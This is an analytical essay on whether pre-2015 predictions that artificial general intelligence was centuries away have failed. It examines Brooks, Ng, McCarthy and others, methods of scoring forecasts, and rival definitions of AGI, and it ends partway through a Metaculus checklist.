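# Were the "AGI is far away" predictions wrong? Definitions, hindsight and selective quotation in judging pre-2015 skeptics

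## What the skeptics said, and why the verdict is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, able to do most of what a person can, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess or labels photographs. Researchers disagree about how many human tasks an AI must do, and how well, to qualify. Between 2011 and early 2015, several prominent people in computing said publicly that AGI was many decades or even centuries away, often in response to warnings that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Critics now quote these statements as failed predictions, citing AI's progress since 2020. Defenders reply that AGI has still not arrived, or that nobody can judge a forecast about centuries after a dozen years.

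Researchers call a person's forecast of when AGI will come a timeline, and the useful ones give probabilities by year. In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which cites a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI. The survey asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) was 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. One person's median forecast is the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, so someone whose median is 2050 has not predicted that AGI will arrive in that year.

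### The warnings and the replies

The argument over dates began with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match people around 2029 and the "singularity", when machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, to come in the mid-2040s. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covered their article just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York.

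AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Human-level AI takes software as well as hardware, and the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045, because science advances irregularly and because the mind turns out to be more complicated as researchers learn more about it, which they called a "complexity brake". AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about AI timelines, found the argument too qualitative to settle anything, because even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, that alone does not show that human-level AI will take more than 34 years.

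The subject reached a much larger public in 2014. Stephen Hawking co-wrote an article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists, urging people not to be complacent about superintelligent machines. In August Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was published on 3 September. It argued that a machine good enough at science and planning might improve itself very quickly and come to treat people as competition, even without malice. At MIT on 24 October, Musk said of AI that if he were to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) omitted both the guess and the "probably". On 2 December, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said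 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied on 11 November in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), telling readers to relax. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but Brooks argued that it gave a machine no grasp of what a cat is and no goals of its own, and that faster computers would not supply either. He compared the problem with flight. Engineers had had winged aircraft for over a century before they got one to land on a branch, and they succeeded because of new mathematics about stalling wings, with computing power only a help.

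Some skeptics weren't predicting when AGI would arrive. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave no dates in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He complained that talk of AI as a new kind of creature was a religious story laid over useful engineering, and that it hid the unpaid people whose data made the software work. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, argued that computers have no real beliefs or motives and so cannot turn on us out of malice. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, sounded calm about the dangers when he spoke to the BBC, but he expected full AI within "the next few decades", so he shouldn't be counted among those who thought it was far away.

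*Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) gives a rough idea of how much of the dispute was about timing. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, listed nine of his own replies to critics and tagged each with its subject. Timelines come up in six. The other tags include confusion about malevolence, confusion about consciousness and, in one case, how much electrical power a thinking machine would need.

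The AI-risk proponents (people who thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic and deserved early attention) did not simply side with Kurzweil on timing. MIRI's reply to Brooks called his point about computing power "entirely correct". It also noted that Bostrom expected AGI later than the surveyed experts did, and that he thought their answers gave too little probability to dates after 2075 or even 2100. The proponents argued for starting early because nobody knew the date and because a safe AGI would probably be harder to build than an unsafe one. If AGI were 200 years away and safe AGI 250, the long wait would not be reassuring. Russell answered those who saw no risk for centuries with an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and less than twenty-four hours later Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single example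 cannot show how often confident experts are proved wrong so quickly.

The blogger Scott Alexander went further in May 2015. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he argued that the two camps hardly differed over when human-level AI would arrive and disagreed instead about "when we should start preparing". Brooks is an exception, since he plainly expected a much longer wait than Bostrom did. But Alexander was partly right about the remarks that critics now quote. Most of them offered advice on what to worry about and gave a date as the reason, and either the advice or the date could be wrong without the other being wrong.

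### The claims and their dates

Allen and Greaves are the earliest of the skeptics usually named, and *Existential risk from AI*, an online page of excerpts, quotes them directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier taken a milder view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century and said only that this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam took a similar position in a 2014 interview for Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*. He said that smarter-than-human AI would change the world a lot, but that most work in the field had nothing to do with building minds capable of general reasoning.

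Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People often cite this remark alongside pre-2015 predictions, but it falls just outside that period. He made it in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which was online by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it in a notice with the same title.

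Ng was more careful in the interview than the slogan suggests. The reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng said that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and the reporter remarked that this did not answer the question. Ng then used the Mars comparison to explain why he did not work on the problem: a colony on Mars might one day be dangerously crowded, but nobody can do anything productive about that now. When he mentioned a span of time, he put "I don't know" in the middle of it. A year later, in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), the comparison was a single line about killer robots and Mars. In a later talk, reported in Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, he repeated it and said that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did.

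Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, also belongs to this borderline group. In May 2015, Alexander quoted him dismissing questions about the singularity, then quoted a fuller answer in which LeCun said that even a very distant risk called for thought and precautions.

| Speaker | Date | Exact words | What the words are about | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Allen and Mark Greaves | October 2011 | "a very long time coming" | Kurzweil's singularity | *Existential risk from AI* |
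| Ramez Naam | 2014 | "tremendously harder and further away" than the keenest enthusiasts believe | Smarter-than-human AI | Gizmodo |
| Rodney Brooks | 11 November 2014 | "the next few hundred years"; "most likely, centuries" | Malevolent AI; AI with a will of its own | Robohub |
| Michael Jordan, machine-learning researcher, in Brooks's paraphrase | November 2014 | "decades or centuries" | A full understanding of the brain's deep principles | Robohub |
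| Andrew Ng (after the cut-off) | February 2015 | "Maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands" | AI that turns evil | Splinter |
| Yann LeCun (probably after the cut-off) | By May 2015 | "so far out that we can write science fiction about it" | The singularity | Slate Star Codex |

The fourth column shows the main difficulty, which is that none of these phrases is about AGI itself. Jordan's is about neuroscience, and it would be no surprise if engineers built AGI without first understanding the brain. Brooks's comes closest, since he went on to discuss human-level AI in general, although in the same essay he called the time scale "a completely open question". The phrases also lack years. For Allen and Greaves we can use 2045, the date given by Kurzweil, whom they were answering, but the rest offer only "centuries", "further" or "far out". By contrast, *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate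 Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a bet with an end date, in which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $10,000 against Kurzweil that no computer would pass for human before 2030. Passing for human is not the same as AGI either.

### Wrong, right or too early to say

*Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) is a small example of the critics' reading. Its title sums up the argument that a few years of research had brought close a problem Ng had called as remote as overpopulation on Mars. It is hard to deny that the progress was large, but whether it amounts to AGI is a separate question. Unless it does, critics can say that the skeptics' forecasts look shaky, but not that they have already failed.

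Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say that AI already has human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion of their February commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. They judge machines as people judge one another, by accumulating evidence. Johnson's account for the University of California describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. Chen and colleagues held that the leading language models had already reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third. On that view, AGI arrived within about eleven years of Brooks's essay.

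The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for language models, predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not come in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still say otherwise in public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had anticipated this kind of disagreement in an interview that Alexander quoted in 2015. Legg expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

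Brooks has graded his own predictions, though not the 2014 essay. On 1 January 2018 he published a set of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He admitted that he had expected some big new thing in AI from 2023 onward but had no idea it would be large language models. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

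He also explained there that when something seems to arrive sooner than he predicted but is not what its promoters had promised, he claims his prediction as accurate. His example is the driverless taxi that calls on remote human helpers. He made an exception for his prediction about driverless taxis in fifty American cities, where he agreed to count cars with remote helpers. This makes that prediction easier to disprove, which counts against any suspicion that his rule protects him from ever being wrong.

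Suppose somebody said in November 2014, "Human-level AI is decades away." By the standard of Chen and colleagues, the prediction failed, since "decades" means at least twenty years and human-level AI took about eleven. Marcus's readers can call it undecided, because in their view AGI has not arrived, and the twenty years don't end until November 2034. They can also call it a success if they take it as advice to somebody planning the next ten years, since by their standard those years passed without AGI. Whether the prediction has already failed depends on what counts as human-level AI, but the choice between "undecided" and "success" depends only on what the speaker was promising.

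## Turning a remark into a forecast that can be scored

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how well experts predict events. He cannot measure the accuracy of much of what pundits say. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that they had "mastered the art of appearing to go out on a limb". They describe something vivid but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict world events, require entrants to put explicit probabilities on well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods.

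To be scored, a forecast needs an event described clearly enough that people with opposing views can agree on whether it has happened, a date or range of dates, a probability, and any conditions it depends on. The probability matters because "AGI by 2050" means something different at 20% than at 90%. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* gives an example of a conditional question, which is whether Chinese citizens will have access to Facebook or Twitter if a foreign company wins a contract to provide internet service in Shanghai's free-trade zone within two years. If no foreign company wins the contract, answers to that question can't be scored as right or wrong.

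The event is usually the hardest part. In another session of the 2015 *Edge Master Class*, Tetlock said that a question passes the "clairvoyance test" when its answer leaves little room for debate. He admitted that questions this strict tend to be about small things, while people care about large ones, such as whether China is becoming more aggressive. He suggested asking a cluster of small questions whose answers each shift the odds on the large one a little.

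*AI prediction case study 1*, an analysis of old forecasts about AI, uses a looser standard. It counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, so long as someone who believes it would expect different outcomes than someone who doesn't. Many of the skeptics' remarks qualify as predictions under this standard, but it doesn't specify how to score them.

### Brooks's sentence, part by part

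In his November 2014 Robohub essay, Brooks wrote that it was "a mistake to be worrying" that people would build malevolent AI within "the next few hundred years".

The event is malevolent AI, by which Brooks meant a machine that intends harm and understands people's goals and motives. Later in the essay, he applied "most likely, centuries" to a slightly wider subject, an AI with a will of its own, whether good or bad. But he also required this AI to understand the world directly, to have hands or other tools that could outdo ours, and to know people well enough to outwit them. A program that did most office work better than the staff but had no will of its own would meet some definitions of AGI, but it is not what Brooks was writing about.

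The date is loose but usable. "A few hundred" must mean at least two hundred, so the period runs to 2214 or later.

The verb "worrying" is harder to turn into a forecast. Brooks wrote that worrying about malevolent AI was a mistake, not that it would not exist. Worry can be a mistake because the thing is very unlikely or because nobody can do anything useful about it yet, which was Ng's reason a few months later. Even if Brooks meant that it was unlikely, we can't tell how unlikely, because one person may ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe that another would give up a career to reduce.

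The essay gives no probability. The nearest thing to one is "most likely", so critics who treat Brooks as certain are relying on his tone. People use such phrases to mean very different probabilities. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (Tetlock, 2016) gives a range of 55% to 90% for "probable" and 22% to 89% for "a real possibility". If "most likely" means the same as "probable", Brooks left a 10% to 45% chance that an AI with a will of its own would take less than centuries.

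He attached no conditions to the sentence, though he did attach one to a neighbouring claim. He said he might start to believe that someone could, with extreme luck, simulate a human cortex within 50 years, but only after he had seen a simulated worm brain produce all of the worm's behaviour.

Anyone who wants to score the sentence has to supply what Brooks left out, and there are at least three ways of doing so.

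| Reading | The claim written out | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AGI will not exist before 2214. | AGI before 2214, by a definition that the judge states |
| Malevolence | No AI with a will of its own and a wish to harm people will exist before 2214. | Such an AI before 2214; harm done by a faulty or badly instructed machine would not count |
| Advice | People in 2014 should not spend time worrying about malevolent AI. | Reasons available in 2014 for thinking the worry worth its cost, whatever happened afterwards |

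The claim that Brooks has already failed holds only if his remark is read as a forecast about AGI. The sentence itself fits a forecast about malevolent AI better, and the end of the essay, where Brooks called such worry an "immense waste of time", fits reading the remark as advice.

Still, the critics had some basis for the AGI reading, because Brooks moved between human-level AI, AI with a will and malevolent AI without warning readers that these might arrive at very different times. The malevolence reading is also hard to score, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine wants anything. Searle would deny that a computer had real motives whatever it did, so by his standard the forecast could never be proved wrong.

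Brooks comes closer to a proper forecast near the end of the essay, where he writes that if we are "spectacularly lucky" we will have AI with the intentionality of a lizard over the next 30 years. That gives a deadline of November 2044 and a rough probability, since "spectacularly lucky" must mean a small chance. An AI with clearly more intention than a lizard before then would count against him. But Brooks named no test of how much intention a lizard has, so two judges could watch the same software agent plan a holiday and disagree about whether it has more.

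### What the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered

In a reply published on 8 January 2015, MIRI challenged the inference from the forecast to the advice. It separated volition, meaning whether a machine has wants of its own, from capability, meaning how good it is at bringing about an outcome. Bostrom's worry was about capability. MIRI gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. A person whose life depended on beating it would care how well it played and would have no reason to ask whether it wanted to win. MIRI also noted that in 2012 defective trading software, without any malice, cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes.

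If MIRI was right about this, Brooks's forecast about malevolence could come true and his advice could still be bad. Perhaps no machine will want to hurt anybody before 2214, but a very capable one might do enormous damage in 2050 while pursuing a badly specified goal. Defenders of Brooks therefore can't vindicate his advice by pointing out that no evil robots have appeared. Critics can't refute his forecast about machines with a will by citing AI's examination results, either.

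MIRI then asked what the timeline was based on. Brooks had cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of past AI predictions to show that everybody was guessing. Sotala commented that it was curious to say nobody knew and then, in the next paragraph, be very confident that human-level AI was too distant to worry about. He argued that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be too confident in either direction.

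The reply made the same point with aircraft. A scientifically literate person in 1850, knowing how many flying machines had failed, could reasonably have doubted that anyone would build a working one within 60 years. But they would have had no grounds for confidence that flight was centuries away, because distinguishing 50 years from 500 would have required a very good model of how flight works. MIRI warned readers about hindsight in this example and acknowledged that we might be in the position of someone in 1750 with AGI.

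This is a good objection to Brooks's reasoning, although a forecaster with poor reasons can still be right. It mainly counts against assigning a high probability to AGI being far away. If the time scale really was "a completely open question", as Brooks wrote, a sensible forecast in 2014 would have given at least some probability to AGI arriving in the 2020s or 2030s.

MIRI's reply also supports the critics. After separating volition from capability, it described Brooks as seeming confident that "general-purpose AI is multiple centuries away". At least one careful opponent therefore took him to be talking about AGI eight weeks after the essay appeared, long before the success of chatbots could have influenced that reading.

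### Five to 500 years, and a "significant" market share

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and organised the field's founding conference in 1956, made a forecast that, unlike Brooks's essay, rules out almost nothing. SAILDART (1987), an archive of old Stanford computer files, has his typed answers to an interviewer's questions. McCarthy wrote that he could only say "between 5 and 500 years" when asked how soon programs would have human-level intelligence.

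The file dates from January 1987, so the range runs from 1992 to 2487. Once 1992 had come without human-level AI, the forecast could not fail for another 495 years. McCarthy loosened it further in some later slides, to "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", which is hard to call a range because both ends are only a "maybe".

McCarthy was admitting ignorance, because AI had conceptual problems that nobody had yet formulated. He noted that science had taken 100 years to get from Mendel to the genetic code. Planners can learn from his answer not to count on either a short wait or a long one, which is close to what Sotala recommended to Brooks. But McCarthy earns no credit for accuracy, because AGI in 1995, 2026 or 2400 would have fit his answer equally well.

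A few lines later, McCarthy was bolder. He expected industrial robots with vision to become economically important in 5 to 10 years, and he doubted that household servant robots would arrive in less than 50 (before 2037). The servant forecast has a date and a rough probability (less than half), so we can nearly score it, but the result depends on what counts as a servant. Brooks says that a company he helped to found has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. McCarthy was wrong if a robot vacuum cleaner counts, but he may yet be right if a servant also has to cook and do the laundry.

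Vague wording can make a forecast look wrong as well as right. On 30 April 2007, shortly before the iPhone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said that there was "no chance" of its getting "any significant market share". Tetlock and Gardner consider this forecast too vague to judge, even though it looks absurd in hindsight, partly because Ballmer did not define "significant", according to Shortform's summary of *Superforecasting*. The Investor's Podcast, summarising the same chapter, adds that he never said which market he meant.

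Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions: a look back* (2008) prints a longer version of Ballmer's answer about the iPhone. He said that of the 1.3 billion phones sold, he would prefer to have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% than to have "2% or 3%, which is what Apple might get". So he meant a share of all mobile phones, including cheap ones, and evidently considered 3% too small to be significant.

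The fuller quotation still has no date, so 2% or 3% could be right for one year and wrong for the next. It also combines "no chance", which is absolute, with "might", which on Tetlock's list means anything from 9% to 64%. But it is much easier to judge than the famous line alone. Anyone scoring the skeptics should read the surrounding sentences before calling a remark vague or wrong.

### The predictions that Brooks dated

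Brooks knew the case for precision. In Tetlock's 2015 class, he told the group how NASA had replaced "very fuzzy" descriptions of new technology with ten or twelve defined levels of readiness. He said a few explicit labels could change how people think.

Brooks attached time labels to his own predictions of 1 January 2018. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. Brooks (2022) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he made the predictions because he saw immense hype about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and a public drawing conclusions from it. He has kept the original wording and adds later comments in a separate column, so readers can see where he has reinterpreted something.

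These predictions do far better on the four-part test than the sentence from 2014 because they include events and dates, though no probabilities. Some of the events are easy to check, such as electric cars reaching 30% of US car sales, but others, such as a robot that seems as faithful as a dog, depend heavily on who is judging.

A more serious limitation of the NET label is that a prediction fails only if the technology comes early. It succeeds if the technology comes on time, a century late or never. Brooks is open about this. In his review of 26 July 2026, he called his predictions about people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expected to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. A long run of such successes supports his general view that technologies arrive later than their promoters promise, but it is weak evidence that he knows how much later.

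His BY predictions can fail in the other direction, and he has marked some as failures. He had expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. In the July review he conceded he had been too optimistic, since Virgin Galactic was still building new vehicles and Blue Origin had paused its tourist flights for two years.

Brooks had also expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational program that kept long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. In his January 2026 scorecard, he marked this as too optimistic as well, because he thought language models still needed some form of memory for past episodes. A more lenient judge might have passed it, given how fluent chatbots had become. By being strict, Brooks gave himself one fewer correct prediction but protected his broader view that AI is harder than it looks, so it would be better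 if someone else did the marking.

In July he graded seven predictions before their deadlines, which left 19 open. Most of these early grades are easy to defend. For example, electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US sales in 2025, so they had no realistic chance of reaching 30% in 2026. But that reasoning works because the deadline was only a few months away, and it would not help with a forecast with two centuries left.

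None of his tables has a row for AGI. The nearest entry is a robot with a real idea of its own existence, or one that understands people as a six-year-old does, which he labelled "not in my lifetime". To find AGI mentioned by name, we have to turn to a blog post from May 2019.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks described a survey from a book by Martin Ford in which 18 people gave a year for AGI, with an average of 2099. Brooks had answered 2200, but now wished he had said 2300, the year he was using in his talks. He told a reader who objected to the title that the "delay" was ironic, because only people's perception of the date had moved. *AI has been delayed*, a short note about the post on another website, says Brooks predicted that AGI "will not occur before 2300". But Brooks had not called 2300 the earliest possible year or given it a probability.

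Brooks's argument in the post supports a much earlier date. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car, so AGI can't come before cars that drive themselves anywhere. He understood Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's driverless-car project, to be predicting such cars in 30 to 50 years. On that estimate, AGI would arrive no earlier than 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought the true wait was much longer, but he based the remaining two centuries on his own judgment, not on this argument. The survey's average of 2099, which he considered wildly optimistic, is also consistent with the argument.

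### Reading the 2014 essay through the 2019 post

There is a decent case for using Brooks's clear statement of 2019 to settle what he meant in 2014. The author and the broad subject are the same, and 2200 or 2300 is about what "a few hundred years" would suggest. He also made the statement in May 2019, before the chatbots that critics now point to existed, so he can't have chosen his years to make the old essay look better in light of them, as people might suspect if he offered an explanation today.

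On the other hand, Brooks could have believed in 2014 that both AGI and malevolent AI were centuries away, and written about only one of them. He could also have changed his mind over the next five years. In 2014 he called the time scale of AI completely open, but by 2019 he had given a specific year and already wanted to replace it with a later one.

We also shouldn't take all of Brooks's later figures literally. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he wrote that in surveys about human-level AI he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person's. That can't be true of Ford's survey. If 18 answers averaged 2099 and his was 2200, the other 17 averaged about 2093. At least one of those must have been that late or later, so Brooks's wait was at most about two and a half times the next longest.

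A later statement can reasonably help us choose between meanings that the earlier words allow, but it shouldn't add anything they lack. The 2019 post makes the AGI reading of the essay somewhat more likely, but it can't give the 2014 sentence a probability or turn advice about worrying into a forecast.

Critics who want an AGI forecast from Brooks can quote the years 2200 and 2300 rather than reconstruct one. They would then have to accept what he meant by AGI in that post, which was a machine with human-level capabilities that could, among other things, drive a car at least as well as a person.

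## Definitions of AGI and the verdict each one gives

Brooks required an AGI to be able to drive a car. Some other definitions can be met by a program that handles only text, while others require machines that can do every job in the economy. Two people can therefore agree about everything GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Where the term came from

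Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone adopted it. He meant AI that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or the armed forces.

The term reappeared around 2002, apparently independently, when Shane Legg suggested it as the title for a book on thinking machines that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was putting together. Legg had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind. They and a few colleagues wanted to distinguish their aim from the narrow programs that most of the field was building. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building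 real thinking machines.

Gubrud's definition of AGI required both breadth and high capability, whereas Goertzel's circle cared mostly about breadth. They expected machines to eventually go well beyond people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Much of the present argument comes from confusing how many kinds of task a machine can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The early large language models could attempt almost any text-based task but did most of them badly.

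### What counts under each definition

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig judge AGI by breadth alone. In a 2023 essay they said AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text is an unusual kind of narrow task, because a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. People can then ask the model for an open-ended range of things. Musser points out that human brains keep language and reasoning separate, since people who lose their language after an injury can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation.

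By this standard, AGI arrived within nine years of Brooks's essay. But the standard requires no minimum level of skill, so it is an odd one to use against Brooks, who was talking about *human-level* AI.

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which machines pass when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that they can do acceptably. The fraction is the best part of the idea because it lets people debate a percentage instead of a yes or no. Machines in 2026 would get a partial score, far below a full one, since people still do the plumbing, nursing and cooking.

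The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) varies between expert surveys. In the 2013 survey that MIRI cited against Brooks, it meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In a much larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2023, it meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No machine meets the second definition, and probably none will meet the first while robots lag behind software.

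*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, shows how much the wording matters. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". A machine that can do every task in an occupation should be able to do the occupation, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption, so either many of them ignored the instruction or the word "occupation" made them picture something harder.

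OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. Cotra disagreed, and the wording gives her a good deal of support. A model isn't obviously "highly autonomous" if a person sets up its tasks and checks its results, even if its work is excellent, and much valuable work is physical. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that took over all of those jobs would still do just under half of all work, measured by wages, although it could make up the difference with the desk work in other jobs.

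The threshold can also rise even if the charter's wording stays the same. When AI makes a kind of work cheap, that work becomes a smaller share of what is economically valuable, and the work humans still do becomes a larger share. An AI that could have done most of the valuable work of 2018 might not be able to do most of the valuable work of 2030.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grade a system's skill separately from its breadth instead of setting a single threshold. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, with two further levels above that. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging" and thought "Competent" was closest to what many people had previously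 meant by AGI.

The best models of late 2026 are arguably "Competent", because the scheme leaves out physical work. But nobody can complete the grading. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that it is still unsettled which tasks should count and how to sample them.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, did write a list of tasks, for a bet they made at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten things by the end of 2027. Seven of them are within the powers of some ordinary person or trained professional:

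- follow a new film and explain its plot
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief with no made-up cases
- write 10,000 lines of code without bugs for a customer who isn't a programmer
- turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

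Since only seven of the tasks are ordinary ones, Brundage needs at least one from the prize-winning group. That is a strange requirement for *human-level* intelligence, because almost no human could meet it, though AI may find it easier than most people would. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the organisation behind a series of AGI research conferences, describes a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into checkable form and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the other model's work. As of 10 September, when AGI Society wrote, the proof still awaited independent scrutiny. If it holds up, Brundage could reasonably offer it as evidence for two of the eight tasks he needs, and the bet has more than a year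 to run.

Transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI because it concerns what AI has done to the world. By late 2026 AI had not transformed the economy on that scale, and investors did not seem to expect it to soon. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that explosive growth should show up in real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and businesses have more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. Interest rates are evidence of what investors believe, and investors could be mistaken.

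Some people use the same term for a much lower threshold. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising it is a machine. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. That threshold is closer to Nilsson's test than to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

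| Definition | Threshold | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, by 2023 |
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | The jobs people ordinarily do, scored as a fraction | In part |
| HLMI, 2013 survey | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | Probably not |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No |
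| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Disputed, and not shown |
| "Emerging" AGI, DeepMind, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks, about as well as an unskilled person | Yes, by 2023 |
| "Competent" AGI, DeepMind, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks, as well as the median skilled adult | Plausibly, but there is no agreed test |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten listed tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
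| Transformative AI | An effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's | No |

### An old Atari game and the rule about one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, tried to replace this kind of argument with a checklist. Anthony is the username of Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting website Metaculus, where he posted the question on 18 January 2020. Forecasters predict when the first AI will be able to do four things, all of which Aguirre considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

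1. Reliably pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner was an annual chatbot contest that has since ended.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, which a reader can resolve only by understanding the situation.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
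4. Learn the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

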